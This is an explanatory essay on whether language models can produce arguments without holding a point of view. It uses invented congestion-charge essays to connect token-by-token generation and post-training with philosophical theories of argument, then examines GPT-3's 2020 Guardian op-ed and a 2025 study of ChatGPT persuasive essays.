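# Can Language Models Make Arguments Without a Point of View?

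## What is being asked, and how does a language model write an essay?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to produce more text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People ask them for summaries, letters and code, and also for arguments, such as the case for a policy, the objections to a theory, or a speech for one side of a school debate. The assistant will usually argue for whichever side the user names, and then for the other side if asked. A human debater can do that too, but has views of their own, whatever the speech contains. People disagree about whether a model has anything comparable to those views, and whether it needs them to make an argument.

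An invented case will serve as the running example. A user asks a chat assistant for a short essay in favour of a congestion charge, a fee that drivers pay to enter a city centre at busy hours. In a fresh conversation the user asks the same model for an essay against the charge. Both essays come back fluent and well organised. Cut down to premises and conclusion, the essay in favour runs:

- Each car that enters the centre at rush hour slows everyone behind it, and its driver pays nothing for the delay.
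- A charge would persuade some drivers to travel later or take the bus.
- The city could spend the revenue on more frequent buses.
- So the city should introduce a congestion charge.

And the essay against:

- A flat fee takes a bigger share of a cleaner's wage than of a lawyer's.
- Many rush-hour drivers work fixed shifts and live where no bus runs.
- Shops in the centre would lose customers to retail parks outside the zone.
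- So the city should not introduce a congestion charge.

Several questions are easily confused here. One is whether the text has the structure of an argument, meaning one or more premises offered, or fit to be offered, as reasons for a conclusion. This depends only on the text, so a reader can check whether the sentence about bus revenue supports the charge without knowing who or what wrote it. Another is whether the text was aimed at its conclusion, which depends on what happened during the writing. Something in the model may have directed the text toward the conclusion, so that the bus sentence is there because it helps, or each sentence may merely have followed plausibly from the one before. The example complicates this second question because the user supplied the conclusion in the request.

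Each essay has a standpoint, the position it defends, and the two standpoints contradict each other. A point of view, by contrast, is a position that a speaker holds across occasions. We cannot tell from the two essays whether the model has a point of view, because the user chose the side each time. A better test would be to ask the question neutrally, many times and in many wordings, and check whether the answers consistently favor one side.

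These properties don't always occur together. A person with firm opinions about traffic may write an essay with no discernible structure, and a hired speechwriter may aim every sentence at a conclusion she rejects. We can also ask whether a text must come from an author with an aim or a point of view to be called an argument. It helps to distinguish an argument, which one can write down and assess, from arguing, the act of putting premises forward as reasons. Someone could accept that both essays are arguments and still deny that the model argued.

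### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the simplest version of this loop, in which the software always picks the most likely token.

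Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole text:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token in position $i$, and the bar means "given". For a text of three tokens, the product is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment, calls this the autoregressive factorisation. "Autoregressive" means that each step uses the earlier steps as input. A user's prompt is a further condition on every factor. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, write the probability of an output $y$ after a prompt $x$ as the product of the terms $p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$.

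*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) distinguishes two ways to choose a token from these probabilities. The "greedy" setting always takes the most likely token. Sampling picks one at random, weighted by probability, so a token with probability 0.2 is chosen about one time in five. Common sampling methods first discard the least likely tokens and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. With sampling, the same request for a congestion-charge essay produces a different essay on each run.

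The numbers below are invented to show how the prompt shifts the text towards one side. Suppose the essay has reached the words "The charge would", and each word is one token. Each cell gives the probability of the first word, then the probability of the second word given the first. Other continuations take up the remaining probability.

| Next two words | User asked for an essay in favour | User asked for an essay against |
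|---|---|---|
| cut traffic | 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 | 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06 |
| hurt nobody | 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 | 0.65 × 0.02 = 0.013 |
| hurt shops | 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 | 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.39 |

When the request is for an essay in favour, the model is 28 times as likely to write "cut traffic" as "hurt shops". When the request is for an essay against, "hurt shops" is 6.5 times as likely as "cut traffic". The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are the same in both columns, and only the request differs.

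The row for "hurt nobody" shows why one unlucky draw need not spoil the essay. One time in ten, the essay in favour continues with "hurt", a word we would expect from the other side. The model still conditions on the request, so "nobody" becomes the most likely next word and the sentence ends up in favour. Small leanings also multiply. If the model makes ten independent choices of wording, each favouring the supportive option two to one, it is 1,024 times as likely to choose the supportive option every time as to never choose it.

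The formula is an identity of probability theory that holds for any distribution over sequences of tokens, including the columns of a campaigner who drafts from a detailed outline. It therefore does not show that a program which works like this cannot be working toward a later point in the text. It specifies how the probabilities combine, but not how the network calculates each one. That calculation might involve a later word or a conclusion still to come, and *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) cites Anthropic's work on rhyming verse as a case where it does.

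### From a text predictor to an assistant

In pre-training, the first stage of training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that came next in a huge collection of documents. The result is a base model. If the invented figures above came from a base model, the 0.70 for "cut" would estimate the share of documents beginning this way that continue with "cut". If the collection contains both pamphlets for road pricing and letters to the editor against it, the model is trained to continue both.

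Base models are awkward to use for writing essays because they continue the text they are given. A University of New Mexico teaching page shows this with the base version of a small model, Ministral-3-8B. Given a message from somebody overwhelmed at work, the model continues the message, since nothing marks it as one side of a conversation. A base model given "Write an essay in favour of a congestion charge" might similarly continue with a second exam question. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the older remedy, which is to format the input as a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant and let the model continue the assistant's part. Sample conversations can be added before the dialogue if needed, and one early set-up used fourteen. The paper stresses that a base model used this way is still a predictor. The prompt has made helpful answers the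 probable continuation.

Developers now also change the model itself, through post-training. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* lists the main parts: instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of requests and good responses; preference tuning; and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The best-known form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and an optimiser adjusts the language model so that its outputs score well with the second model. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the language model then produces outputs that people prefer, as well as ones that are statistically likely.

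An essay on congestion charges has no answer key, so a model presumably learns to write one more from the preferences of human or model judges than from training on tasks with checkable answers. If the judges reward a clear, well-supported case for whichever side the user named, the model learns to make such a case for either side.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that an assistant is more than a next-token predictor. Their main argument is that a product gains a new function when its makers refine it for a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer refined it for play, with colours and moulds. WD-40 displaces water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little sign that its maker has reworked the formula for that purpose, so by their test it is still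 a water displacer. They argue that language models resemble Play-Doh because developers go on to optimise them for answering questions and giving advice.

Their other argument is that "it predicts the next token" cannot explain why one system might be good on baseball history and another on baking, because it is true of both. For the same reason, it cannot explain why one of the congestion essays opens with delays and the other with cleaners' wages.

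Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* reports the usual rejoinder, that post-training only adds layers to a machine that still runs on next-token prediction. It answers that this confuses levels of description, since at the level where a model predicts tokens, a human brain predicts sense data. The rejoinder is right that post-training leaves the output loop unchanged, but it does change what the probabilities mean. In a post-trained model, the 0.70 for "cut" results from training that rewarded some responses over others, and is no longer an estimate of how documents continue.

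Measurements support this, at least for older models. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families with their RLHF versions on nine collections of text. The RLHF versions were consistently worse at predicting the text, even when it consisted of assistant-style chats, and further training on the same kinds of text did not close the gap. Their answers to the same prompt were also much more repetitive. Across 80 prompts with 100 answers each, the most common string of ten units appeared on average in 60 per cent of an RLHF model's answers. When asked how Python differs from JavaScript, one RLHF model repeated long passages word for word, in the same order, in nearly every answer. Li and colleagues interpret these passages as an implicit blueprint, though shared wording alone cannot show that the model has an outline before it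 begins.

Yang and colleagues measured this narrowing, mostly on Llama 2 and Llama 3, by estimating how many next tokens a model is effectively choosing among at each step. They found that post-training cuts the number by a factor of two to five overall, and that at the start of an answer it can fall from 12 to 1.2. But they found that a base model narrows in much the same way once it receives a short opening in an assistant's style. They suspect that post-training mostly steers the model toward sequences it had already learned in pre-training. Marks and colleagues likewise hold that post-training refines one of the many characters a base model can simulate, the Assistant.

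So a finding about a base model may or may not apply to an assistant. A base model continuing a pamphlet writes roughly what would probably have come next in its training documents. That description doesn't fit the assistant in the congestion example well, because its training favoured particular ways of answering a request. Even a better description of the assistant's training wouldn't fully explain the essay, because two other kinds of text can come between the user's request and the essay.

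A system prompt is a block of instructions that a company places before the conversation. In the formula, it is more text in the condition. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells the model to treat a request to argue for a position as one for "the best case its defenders would make, not for Claude's own view". The model should frame the essay as the case others would make and end with opposing perspectives, even where it agrees with the position. An assistant that followed these instructions would do this for both essays above. It would present the first as the case that supporters of the charge make, and end with objections about the cleaner's wages or the shops.

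The same model can run on different instructions in other deployments, and outsiders rarely see all of those instructions. Willison (2026) observes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that parts of the prompt remain unpublished; his evidence is partly the model's own description of what it had received. Such instructions could also bias an essay without the reader's knowledge. In *our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI pledges never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

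Reasoning traces are the other addition. Many current models write working text before the final answer, token by token like everything else, and the answer is then conditional on it. With a trace $z$ between the prompt $x$ and the essay $y$,

$$p(z,y\mid x)=p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

A trace for the first essay might read "lead with the cost of delay, then the shift to buses, end on revenue". If so, the model has written an outline before the essay's first word, which any objection that it cannot look beyond the next token must take into account. Reinforcement learning encourages models to write out such working. *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning* studies the task of determining whether a string of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. When worked-out examples were rare in the training text, next-token training alone needed extreme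 amounts of data or computation, but adding reinforcement learning afterwards led the models to write longer responses and master the task. Whether a trace gives the reasons that actually produced the conclusion, which researchers call its faithfulness, is a separate question.

### The intuition behind the dispute

Many people who know all this still feel that something is missing from the two essays. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* describes what they miss: "We care centrally about the thought process behind words". It says people who assert something in public should stake some reputation on it, take follow-up questions, and change their position over time as a result of actual thinking. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* focuses on the speaker and argues that a program can simulate a speech act, such as an apology or an explanation, without being subject to the norms that bind someone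 who performs one.

This complaint differs from the one about next-token prediction, though people often make both. Grzankowski and colleagues separate them using the phrase "stochastic parrot", which stands for the claim that a model produces strings people can interpret but doesn't grasp their meaning itself. They note that a real parrot doesn't predict next tokens, and that a next-token predictor might in principle use words with meaning. The intuition also concerns whether a speaker means what she says and will stand by it. An argument seems to need someone who means it. Nobody could sincerely believe both that the city should introduce the charge and that it should not, yet one model wrote both essays, and either could pass as the work of someone who believed it.

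## Can there be an argument when nobody is arguing?

People can make an argument, as a newspaper columnist does, or have one, as quarrelling neighbours do. In *Two Concepts of Argument* (1977), Daniel J. O'Keefe complained that students of argumentation rarely acknowledge the difference. He gave the example "Bob and I had an argument and it was refuted," which sounds odd because you can refute a claim made during a quarrel but not the quarrel itself. The philosopher David Hitchcock adds in *The Concept of an Argument* that French has separate verbs, *disputer* for quarrelling and *argumenter* for giving reasons.

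If the congestion-charge essays are arguments, they are the kind that someone makes, not the kind that people have with each other. The essays come from separate conversations and neither replies to the other, though they look like two halves of a dispute when read side by side.

Theorists also disagree about whether an argument that someone makes is an object, such as a set of premises with a conclusion, or an act of arguing. Butterworth (2021), in *Act or Object*, notes that O'Keefe at first compared making an argument to making a promise or an apology, and making a promise is simply promising. By 1982 O'Keefe had changed his mind. Simard Smith and Moldovan (2011), in *Arguments as Abstract Objects*, quote him as saying that an argument is what someone conveys by arguing, just as a promise is what someone conveys by promising. If arguments are acts, the essays contain none unless someone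 argued, but if they are objects, a text might contain one even if nobody argued.

### Arguments that do not come from arguing

Textbooks often describe arguing as a process and an argument as its product. If they are right, we cannot call the first essay an argument until we know whether anyone argued in producing it. Goddu (2011), in *Is ‘argument’ subject to the product/process ambiguity?*, accepts that there are acts of arguing and objects called arguments, but denies that the acts produce the objects.

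Goddu considers several things an argument might be and concludes that none of them is a product of arguing. An argument might be a set of propositions, where a proposition is what a sentence expresses, so that an English sentence and its French translation can express the same one. Sets of propositions are abstract, as numbers are, and on this view nobody produces them. If an argument instead begins to exist when someone groups the propositions together, they can do so without arguing. In one of Goddu's examples, Sally asks Roy for an argument made up entirely of claims that some things are a certain way. Roy answers that some arguments consist only of such claims, and therefore some arguments consist only of such claims. He has given Sally the argument she asked for without trying to convince her of anything. People who do argue have usually put their argument together beforehand, as Goddu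 had before he presented his paper. Finally, if an argument consists of the spoken sentences or the speech acts themselves, it is part of the act of arguing and so cannot be the product of that act.

Sally's request resembles the user's. The user asked for a case in favour of the charge and received premises and a conclusion that fit the request, whether or not anything in the exchange counts as arguing. Roy's example shows that an argument can appear without an act of arguing, but because Roy understood what Sally wanted and put his two propositions together on purpose, it doesn't show that an argument can appear without anybody thinking.

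Goddu leaves open how arguments come about. He suggests that arguing may only make an audience aware of an argument, and that people may discover arguments, much as mathematicians speak of discovering a proof.

### Which groups of propositions are arguments?

If arguments are groups of propositions, we need to know which groups count as arguments. The four propositions in the first essay form a group, but so do its opening sentence, a line from a bus timetable and the fact that Paris is in France. Goddu (2013), commenting on a paper by Steven Patterson, uses the term "classification problem" for the problem of identifying the features that make something an argument.

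Logicians have a cheap solution. Butterworth takes from the logician Mark Sainsbury a distinction between an argument and a claim about an argument. When a logician writes

$$A_1,\dots,A_n\models C$$

she claims that $C$ follows from the premises $A_1$ to $A_n$, meaning that the premises cannot all be true while $C$ is false. The argument itself is only the list of sentences with the last one marked as the conclusion. It makes no claim, and it is an argument whether or not $C$ follows. By this standard both congestion essays are arguments, and both are invalid. A reader could accept everything the first essay says about delays, buses and revenue and consistently deny that the city should introduce the charge, perhaps because she thinks roads should be free to use. That is normal for arguments about policy, whose premises usually support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. The trouble is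 that the timetable line followed by the fact about Paris is also an argument by this standard, just a very bad one. A model that passes so easy a test has not shown much.

The usual solution is to include a person in the definition. A textbook by Irving Copi and Keith Burgess-Jackson requires that someone *claim* that the conclusion follows from the premises. This requirement excludes random lists but still allows bad arguments. Douglas Walton, whom Butterworth quotes, asked, "Claimed by whom?" If the word "so" in the last line of each essay is enough to make the claim, the text is an argument even without a speaker. If only a speaker can make the claim, we still have to ask whether the model is one.

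Patterson suggested that an act-based view could solve the problem by counting only groupings that result from acts of arguing. Goddu replies that arguments don't result from acts of arguing, and that if arguments are acts, we must still say which acts. But he allows that some other activity might distinguish arguments from other groupings, just as some people think the right kind of creative process makes an object a work of art.

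Patterson prefers to treat "argument" as an open concept, starting from clear examples and including anything similar enough to them. Goddu answers that this only changes what counts as a solution, because someone must still decide which similarities matter. Whether the congestion essays count as arguments depends on that decision, since they closely resemble a newspaper opinion column in wording and structure but not in origin.

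### Must someone intend the inference?

Simard Smith and Moldovan also hold that arguments are abstract objects, partly because of how the word "argument" is used in English. They consider whether it has separate meanings for the act and the object, as "bank" does for rivers and money. Linguists can test this with a sentence that needs both meanings at once. If the meanings are separate, the sentence usually sounds absurd, as in "The newspaper fell off the table and fired the editor". Simard Smith and Moldovan find no such absurdity in "His argument was valid, but was so loud that the dog ran away", although validity belongs to the content and loudness to the speech. They also observe that "the argument was difficult" can mean that it was difficult to understand, translate or memorise, and that nobody learns a separate meaning of "argument" for each. They conclude that the word names an abstract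 object and that context sometimes extends it to cover an act.

Goddu disagreed in a commentary that accompanies the conference version of the paper (Simard Smith, Moldovan and Goddu (2011), *Arguments as abstract objects*). He says we might call a speech valid because its content is valid, so the sentence about the dog could be about the speech throughout. He also invents a conversation about a man who has argued in public that the mayor is a corrupt fool. One speaker asks where the argument took place and learns that it was in the city square on market day, and that it was loud. Here "argument" seems to refer to one man's speech. The evidence from usage is inconclusive, but it matters less than it may seem because Simard Smith and Moldovan accept that theorists could coin separate terms for the object and the act.

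The other part of their case, which bears more directly on language models, is that arguments, unlike numbers, begin to exist at a certain time, as chess did. A set of propositions becomes an argument when an agent intends someone to infer one of them from the others by some rule of inference. Anselm, a medieval theologian, devised the ontological argument for God's existence. They say that if he had gone into metalwork instead, and nobody else had thought of drawing its conclusion from its premises, the argument would not exist.

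This clause about intention excludes stories, even if one sentence happens to follow from others, because nobody intended the inference. It also allows the same sentences to express two arguments. Someone draws five red balls and one white ball from a bag and concludes that the bag holds more red balls than white. She may be generalising from a sample, or she may think that a mostly red bag best explains what she drew. Simard Smith and Moldovan count these as different arguments, so we may not be able to tell which one she gave, even from a complete transcript.

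A model that writes down an argument may not have created it. Opponents of flat fees have presumably long drawn conclusions from the premise that a flat fee takes a bigger share of a cleaner's wage than of a lawyer's. If somebody has already drawn the essay's conclusion from the same premises, the argument existed and the model wrote it down again. Simard Smith and Moldovan say that one argument can appear on two pages of a textbook, and pages have no intentions. But they also say that expressing Anselm's argument today requires some agent to intend the conclusion to follow as Anselm did. For a textbook that agent is its author, but for the essay it could be the user, a reader, the model, or an earlier writer whose text was in the training data.

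Suppose that the essay against the charge combines its points about wages, shifts and retail parks in a way that nobody has before. Then no earlier writer can have supplied the intention. Either something in the model did, or the argument began to exist when the user read the essay and took its premises as reasons. The second option oddly implies that if the user generates both essays and opens only one, the unopened one is not yet an argument, however well its sentences fit together. Goddu raises a similar puzzle about Anselm. If Anselm had formed the intention but never recorded it, and someone else formed the same intention eight hundred years later, would the argument have existed in between?

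The puzzles disappear if people discover arguments rather than invent them, because a new combination was then available all along and the model was the first to write it down. A defender of the clause could instead accept the odd consequence. Perhaps an unread essay is not an argument until someone draws the inference, just as a printed list of legal chess moves is not a game until someone plays it.

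Simard Smith and Moldovan describe arguments as creations of *human* intellectual activity, which would exclude models. But their reasoning relies on an agent's intention, so it would apply equally to any other agent that had one. The intention doesn't require believing the argument's conclusion. In the conference version, Simard Smith and colleagues say that a person can mention an argument merely to explain it, or to show where it fails, and still intend a particular inference. A model could therefore meet the intention requirement without any view on road pricing, provided that something in it related the premises to the conclusion in the required way.

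### Arguments that nobody has thought of

Hitchcock once defined an argument as a complex of speech acts. He gave up that definition after Goddu criticised it, because the same premises and conclusion can also be the content of other acts, such as joint inquiry or solitary reasoning. His later analysis does not require anyone to have created the argument, so it allows arguments that nobody has ever thought of or ever will, as long as someone could think and express them.

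On this analysis a simple argument has three parts:

$$\langle\,\text{reasons},\ \text{for or against},\ \text{target}\,\rangle$$

The target is whatever the reasons bear on. The middle part is necessary because the same reason can count for or against a target. Some people cite self-determination as a reason to legalise voluntary euthanasia, and others cite it as a reason not to. A resident might favour the congestion charge because fewer people would drive into the centre, and a shopkeeper might oppose it for the same reason. To build a longer argument, we add another triple whose target is one of the existing reasons. One reason in the essay against the charge is that shops would lose customers. That claim could become the target of a new triple, with the results of a survey of shoppers as the reason.

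Hitchcock treats the reasons in an argument as types of speech act, whereas most logicians treat them as propositions. "Suppose that there is life on other planets" and "There is life on other planets" express the same proposition, but only the second needs evidence when an argument starts from it. A type of speech act need not have any actual instances, so the first essay can contain premises of the asserting type even if no one has asserted them.

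Hitchcock says that an argument someone expresses also needs a person to adduce the reasons, which means to put them forward or entertain them as support for the target or opposition to it. That person need not have supplied both the reasons and the target. You can draw a conclusion from my remark, or offer reasons against my claim. In the congestion case, the user supplied the target, the model's text supplied the reasons, and the word "So" connects them. On Hitchcock's account, whoever is responsible for that connection is the adducer.

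Goddu objected that people can entertain an argument while wondering whether its reasons support its conclusion at all. Hitchcock replied that they are then considering an argument that someone might adduce. Anyone who doubts that a model can adduce anything could describe the essays similarly, as setting out arguments that a person could put forward. A reader can judge whether the reasons in each essay are good even though nobody has put the argument forward. But the abstract definition excludes almost nothing, and Hitchcock says that it covers even the craziest combinations of reasons and targets.

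Butterworth would completely separate the act of arguing from the argument as an object. Many definitions mix the two. For example, "propositions offered in support of a claim" names an object and then describes what someone does with it. Once the two are separated, he argues, the object is only a list of propositions and the act is only asserting. Someone watching the tide go out can say "the tide's out" as news or as a reason to think that she can reach a nearby island, and she asserts the same proposition either way.

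Butterworth still has to explain how asserting becomes arguing. He borrows the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that anyone who asserts something licenses others to draw conclusions from it. As evidence, he mentions that people often respond to an unprompted assertion with "So what?" If the answer is "we can get to the island", the two assertions together make an argument. He offers this as a tentative sketch.

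If the act of arguing and the argument as an object are independent, the essays are arguments in the object sense even if the model didn't argue. Whether it did depends on its ability to assert anything, which philosophers of assertion dispute. Siegel (2023), in *Arguing with Arguments*, similarly holds that some prominent theories are largely right about some senses of "argument" and wrong about others. People who disagree about whether models make arguments may therefore be using the word differently.

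The proposal's weakness is that neither half accounts for how one sentence bears on another. A list of propositions can be unconnected, and a person can assert a dozen things without arguing. The first essay looks like an argument because the sentence about bus revenue bears on the final line. The proposal therefore relies heavily on the sketch about licensing inferences to explain that connection.

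### Arguing as an attempt to convince

The best-known act account comes from Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who founded pragma-dialectics, a theory of how two parties can resolve a difference of opinion by exchanging reasons. Their 2004 definition, which Goddu quotes, describes argumentation as a verbal, social and rational activity in which the arguer puts forward propositions that justify or refute a standpoint, in order to convince a reasonable critic that the standpoint is acceptable. A listener is convinced in their sense only if she has considered the reasons, so changing her position because of threats or charm doesn't count.

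Their 1984 book, *Speech Acts in Argumentative Discussions*, analyses argumentation as a complex speech act. Each sentence is an assertion, and the sentences together perform the further act of defending a standpoint. For a speaker who defends a standpoint to a listener, the felicity conditions run roughly as follows:

- **Content:** The speaker puts forward a group of assertions, each expressing a proposition.
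- **Essential condition:** Putting them forward counts as an attempt to justify the standpoint to the listener's satisfaction.
- **Preparatory conditions:** The speaker believes that the listener does not already fully accept the standpoint, will accept the premises, and will accept them as a justification.
- **Sincerity conditions:** The speaker believes that the standpoint is acceptable, that the premises are acceptable, and that they do justify the standpoint.

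We can identify the first essay's standpoint from its text, and its sentences look like assertions. But we can't tell from the text whether the preparatory conditions are met. The user who requested the essay may already support the charge, or may want it for a class and have no opinion. The model seems even less likely to meet the sincerity conditions, since a single speaker behind both essays would have to find two contradictory standpoints acceptable. But speech act theorists generally hold that an insincere promise is still a promise, though a defective one. If the same is true of arguing, the contradiction between the essays does not show that nobody argued. Whether anybody did depends more on the essential condition, which is that producing the text counts as an attempt to justify something to someone.

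Van Eemeren and Grootendorst also use the word "argumentation" for the text that the activity produces. Their scheme has no obvious place for a text produced without that activity. Goddu acknowledges that if arguments are groups of speech acts, they cannot exist without acts of arguing, and so cannot exist without an arguer.

Jacobs (2024), in *Arguments and Speech Acts Reconsidered*, raises three objections to this account, developing points that he and Sally Jackson made in the 1980s. The objections rely on a standard distinction between what a speaker does *in* saying something, such as warning a listener, and what the speaker brings about *by* saying it, such as frightening the listener. The speaker has still given a warning if the listener isn't frightened.

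One objection is that the account reduces the components of an argument to assertions. Examples from other writers seem to support this objection. Hitchcock's "There is a forecast of thundershowers, so let's cancel the picnic" concludes with a suggestion. In Butterworth's "Look at the tide, let's go back", even the reason is phrased as an instruction.

The objection that matters most for language models comes from Jacobs. He says that van Eemeren and Grootendorst equate arguing with intending to get the listener to accept the standpoint, an intention that arguers may or may not have. A student, for instance, may argue in an exam for a thesis that the examiner already holds. A councillor who has lost the vote may set out her reasons again for the minutes. Both seem to be arguing, though neither is trying to change the mind of anyone present.

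Jacobs also objects that the account includes only felicity conditions that suit the aim of convincing. A likely example is the condition that the listener must not already accept the standpoint. It makes sense for a speaker who wants to win someone over, but it would make the student's exam answer defective.

People who deny that models argue often say that a model isn't trying to convince anybody. If Jacobs is right that people also argue without trying to convince, that is a poor reason by itself. Other obstacles remain. In *Sincere and Insincere Arguing*, Dalla Rosa and Mancini (2024) describe arguing as a social practice inseparable from the people who engage in it. On their view, a model's essay still lacks a person who is arguing, even if arguing doesn't require trying to convince.

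The quality of the essay doesn't show whether anyone argued, either. Corredor (2021), in *Illocutionary Performance and Objective Assessment in The Speech Act of Arguing*, distinguishes the felicity conditions of arguing from the objective requirements on it. If these are separate, a text can contain excellent reasons even though nobody argued, just as a person can argue badly.

### What each account asks of the model

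The entries below apply to both congestion essays. Hitchcock and Butterworth each have two rows because each treats the object and the act differently.

| What the account requires | Can the text alone supply it? | What it demands of the producer |
|---|---|---|
| Goddu: an object with whatever features distinguish arguments from other things | Yes, if those features are in the text; he leaves them open | No act of arguing, though perhaps some other activity |
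| Simard Smith and Moldovan: propositions, and an agent who intends the inference | No; it supplies the propositions, and "So" is a clue to the intention | An intention to connect premises and conclusion, unless an earlier writer, the user or a reader supplies it |
| Hitchcock, abstract argument: reasons, a target, and an indication of for or against | Yes | Nothing |
| Hitchcock, expressed argument: someone who adduces the reasons | No; "So" states the connection without showing who makes it | Adducing the reasons, or leaving that to someone else |
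| Butterworth, object: a list of propositions, one marked as the conclusion | Yes | Nothing |
| Butterworth, act: asserting the premises | No | The ability to assert |
| Van Eemeren and Grootendorst: assertions that count as an attempt to justify a standpoint to a listener | No; it supplies the sentences and the standpoint | An attempt to convince, with suitable beliefs about the listener, the premises and the standpoint |
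| The same act without the aim of convincing, as Jacobs's second objection suggests | No | Putting reasons forward, for whatever purpose |

None of these accounts requires a point of view. The sincerity conditions come closest, but a speaker could meet them today by finding the standpoint acceptable and still reject it tomorrow. Therefore, someone who refuses to call the essays arguments because the model has no settled opinion about congestion charges needs a stricter theory than any in the table.

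The rows with no requirements for the producer also set a very low standard for the text. Hitchcock's abstract definition and Butterworth's list would both allow premises that have no bearing on the conclusion. The congestion essays meet a higher standard, since a reader can see how city-centre shops losing customers would count against the charge. But each essay has only three premises, and keeping every part of a text relevant to its conclusion is harder over several pages.

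## Do long texts by language models have the structure of an argument?

Each congestion essay is short enough for a reader to check in a minute. Suppose the essay against the charge were two thousand words long. Each reason should still be relevant to its conclusion. The claim that shops would lose customers now needs its own support, such as the survey of shoppers, so it becomes the conclusion of a sub-argument. The essay should also answer objections. If it mentions that the city could exempt low earners, it should explain why an exemption would not settle the complaint about cleaners' wages. The last paragraph should defend the same thesis as the first. An essay that opens by rejecting the charge and closes by recommending a cheaper one has changed its standpoint, even if every paragraph is sound.

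The structure of an argument is visible in the text itself. The Centre for Argument Technology's *Do LLMs Reason?* (2025) holds that when someone expresses reasoning in language, "the structures that result are arguments", but it leaves open whether models reason. Finding that structure in a text does not show that reasoning produced it.

### An opinion piece from 2020

In September 2020 the *Guardian* published a comment article by GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, arguing that humans have nothing to fear from AI. Hinton and Wagemans examined the article's arguments one by one in *How persuasive is AI-generated argumentation?*.

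The article is a poor example of a long text by a language model because the newspaper's editors assembled it from sections of eight GPT-3 outputs. GPT-3 produced all eight from a prompt that supplied the thesis and introduced the speaker as an AI. The editors claimed they could have run a single output unedited, but a follow-up article the next day revealed that the outputs did not keep to the word limit and contained random lists from the internet.

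Hinton and Wagemans could find an argument in nine of the seventeen paragraphs. The others contained unsupported assertions, questions, or text that the task setters had written. Hinton and Wagemans set aside two of the nine arguments as repetitions and two more because they opposed the article's main claim, then analysed the remaining five in full. Their method is to rewrite each argument as "conclusion, because premise" and check whether the conclusion bears on the topic and adds anything to the premise, whether the premise is acceptable and supports the conclusion, and whether the wording is clear and consistent. They reject an argument if it clearly fails any of these checks.

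One paragraph contains the argument that humans won't have to worry about fighting the AI "because they have nothing to fear". The argument has a premise and a conclusion joined by "because", and it is logically valid. But anyone who doubted the conclusion would doubt the premise for the same reason, and Hinton and Wagemans reject the argument as circular.

Another argument is flawed because it is unclear who "we" refers to. The argument is that robots need rights because we have rights and "Robots are just like us." A writer who says "we" normally means herself and her readers, but this writer has introduced itself as an AI, so it is not one of the humans who have rights. If "we" means robots, the argument is that robots need rights because robots have them. In the same paragraph, the writer objects to forced labour with "We don't want that", where "we" could mean either group. Hinton and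 Wagemans reject the argument as unclear, but they offer a repaired version, that people should give robots rights because robots are just like people. They accept that version as a respectable contribution to the debate about robots, though it has little to do with whether humans should be afraid.

The repair works because the fault was in the character the text presents as its speaker, not in the link between premise and conclusion. Humans wrote nearly all the documents available in 2020, so slipping into a human's "we" is a mistake one would expect from a base model.

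Of the other three arguments, one relied on a likeness between AI and living things that need attention, and another cited an unnamed American reader as an authority. Hinton and Wagemans accepted only the remaining one, that AI is a servant of humans because it only does what humans program it to do. They thought even this argument would not persuade many people, since a servant of some humans can still harm others.

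One acceptable argument in five is a bad score, but it covers only single pairs of premise and conclusion. As Hinton and Wagemans acknowledge, their method does not assess whether a text keeps to one thesis. They noticed occasional contradictions and expected consistency of viewpoint to be a further problem for machine arguers. The two passages they set aside for opposing the main claim would have mattered in a test of consistency, as would the twelfth paragraph, which advises humans to be careful about the evolution of AI. But the editors spliced several outputs together, so readers cannot tell from the article whether GPT-3 contradicted itself within a single run. OpenAI's paper on the model, which Hinton and Wagemans quote, is better evidence. It reported that samples sometimes "lose coherence over sufficiently long passages, contradict themselves" and include sentences that do not follow.

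### Keeping to one thesis

Later models do better at this. In *How Persuasive Could LLMs Be?*, Raffini, Macori and colleagues (2025) had 62 master's students each paste one of two prompts into ChatGPT in April 2025. One prompt was about whether we should incentivise using robots to care for the elderly, and the other was about whether a four-day week raises or lowers productivity. Both called for about 3,000 characters in support of a specific opinion, but neither specified which one.

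The 31 essays on robots follow nearly the same plan. Most have six paragraphs. The first states a thesis, the next four argue for it and the last restates it. One introduction begins with the world's ageing population, cites a World Health Organization forecast, describes a shortage of carers and presents robots as a possible solution. It then asserts that we should incentivise them and lists three reasons. Raffini and colleagues point out that the opening facts sound neutral but already favour the thesis. The same introduction concedes in a subordinate clause that there are concerns about ethics and emotional connection, but recommends robots anyway.

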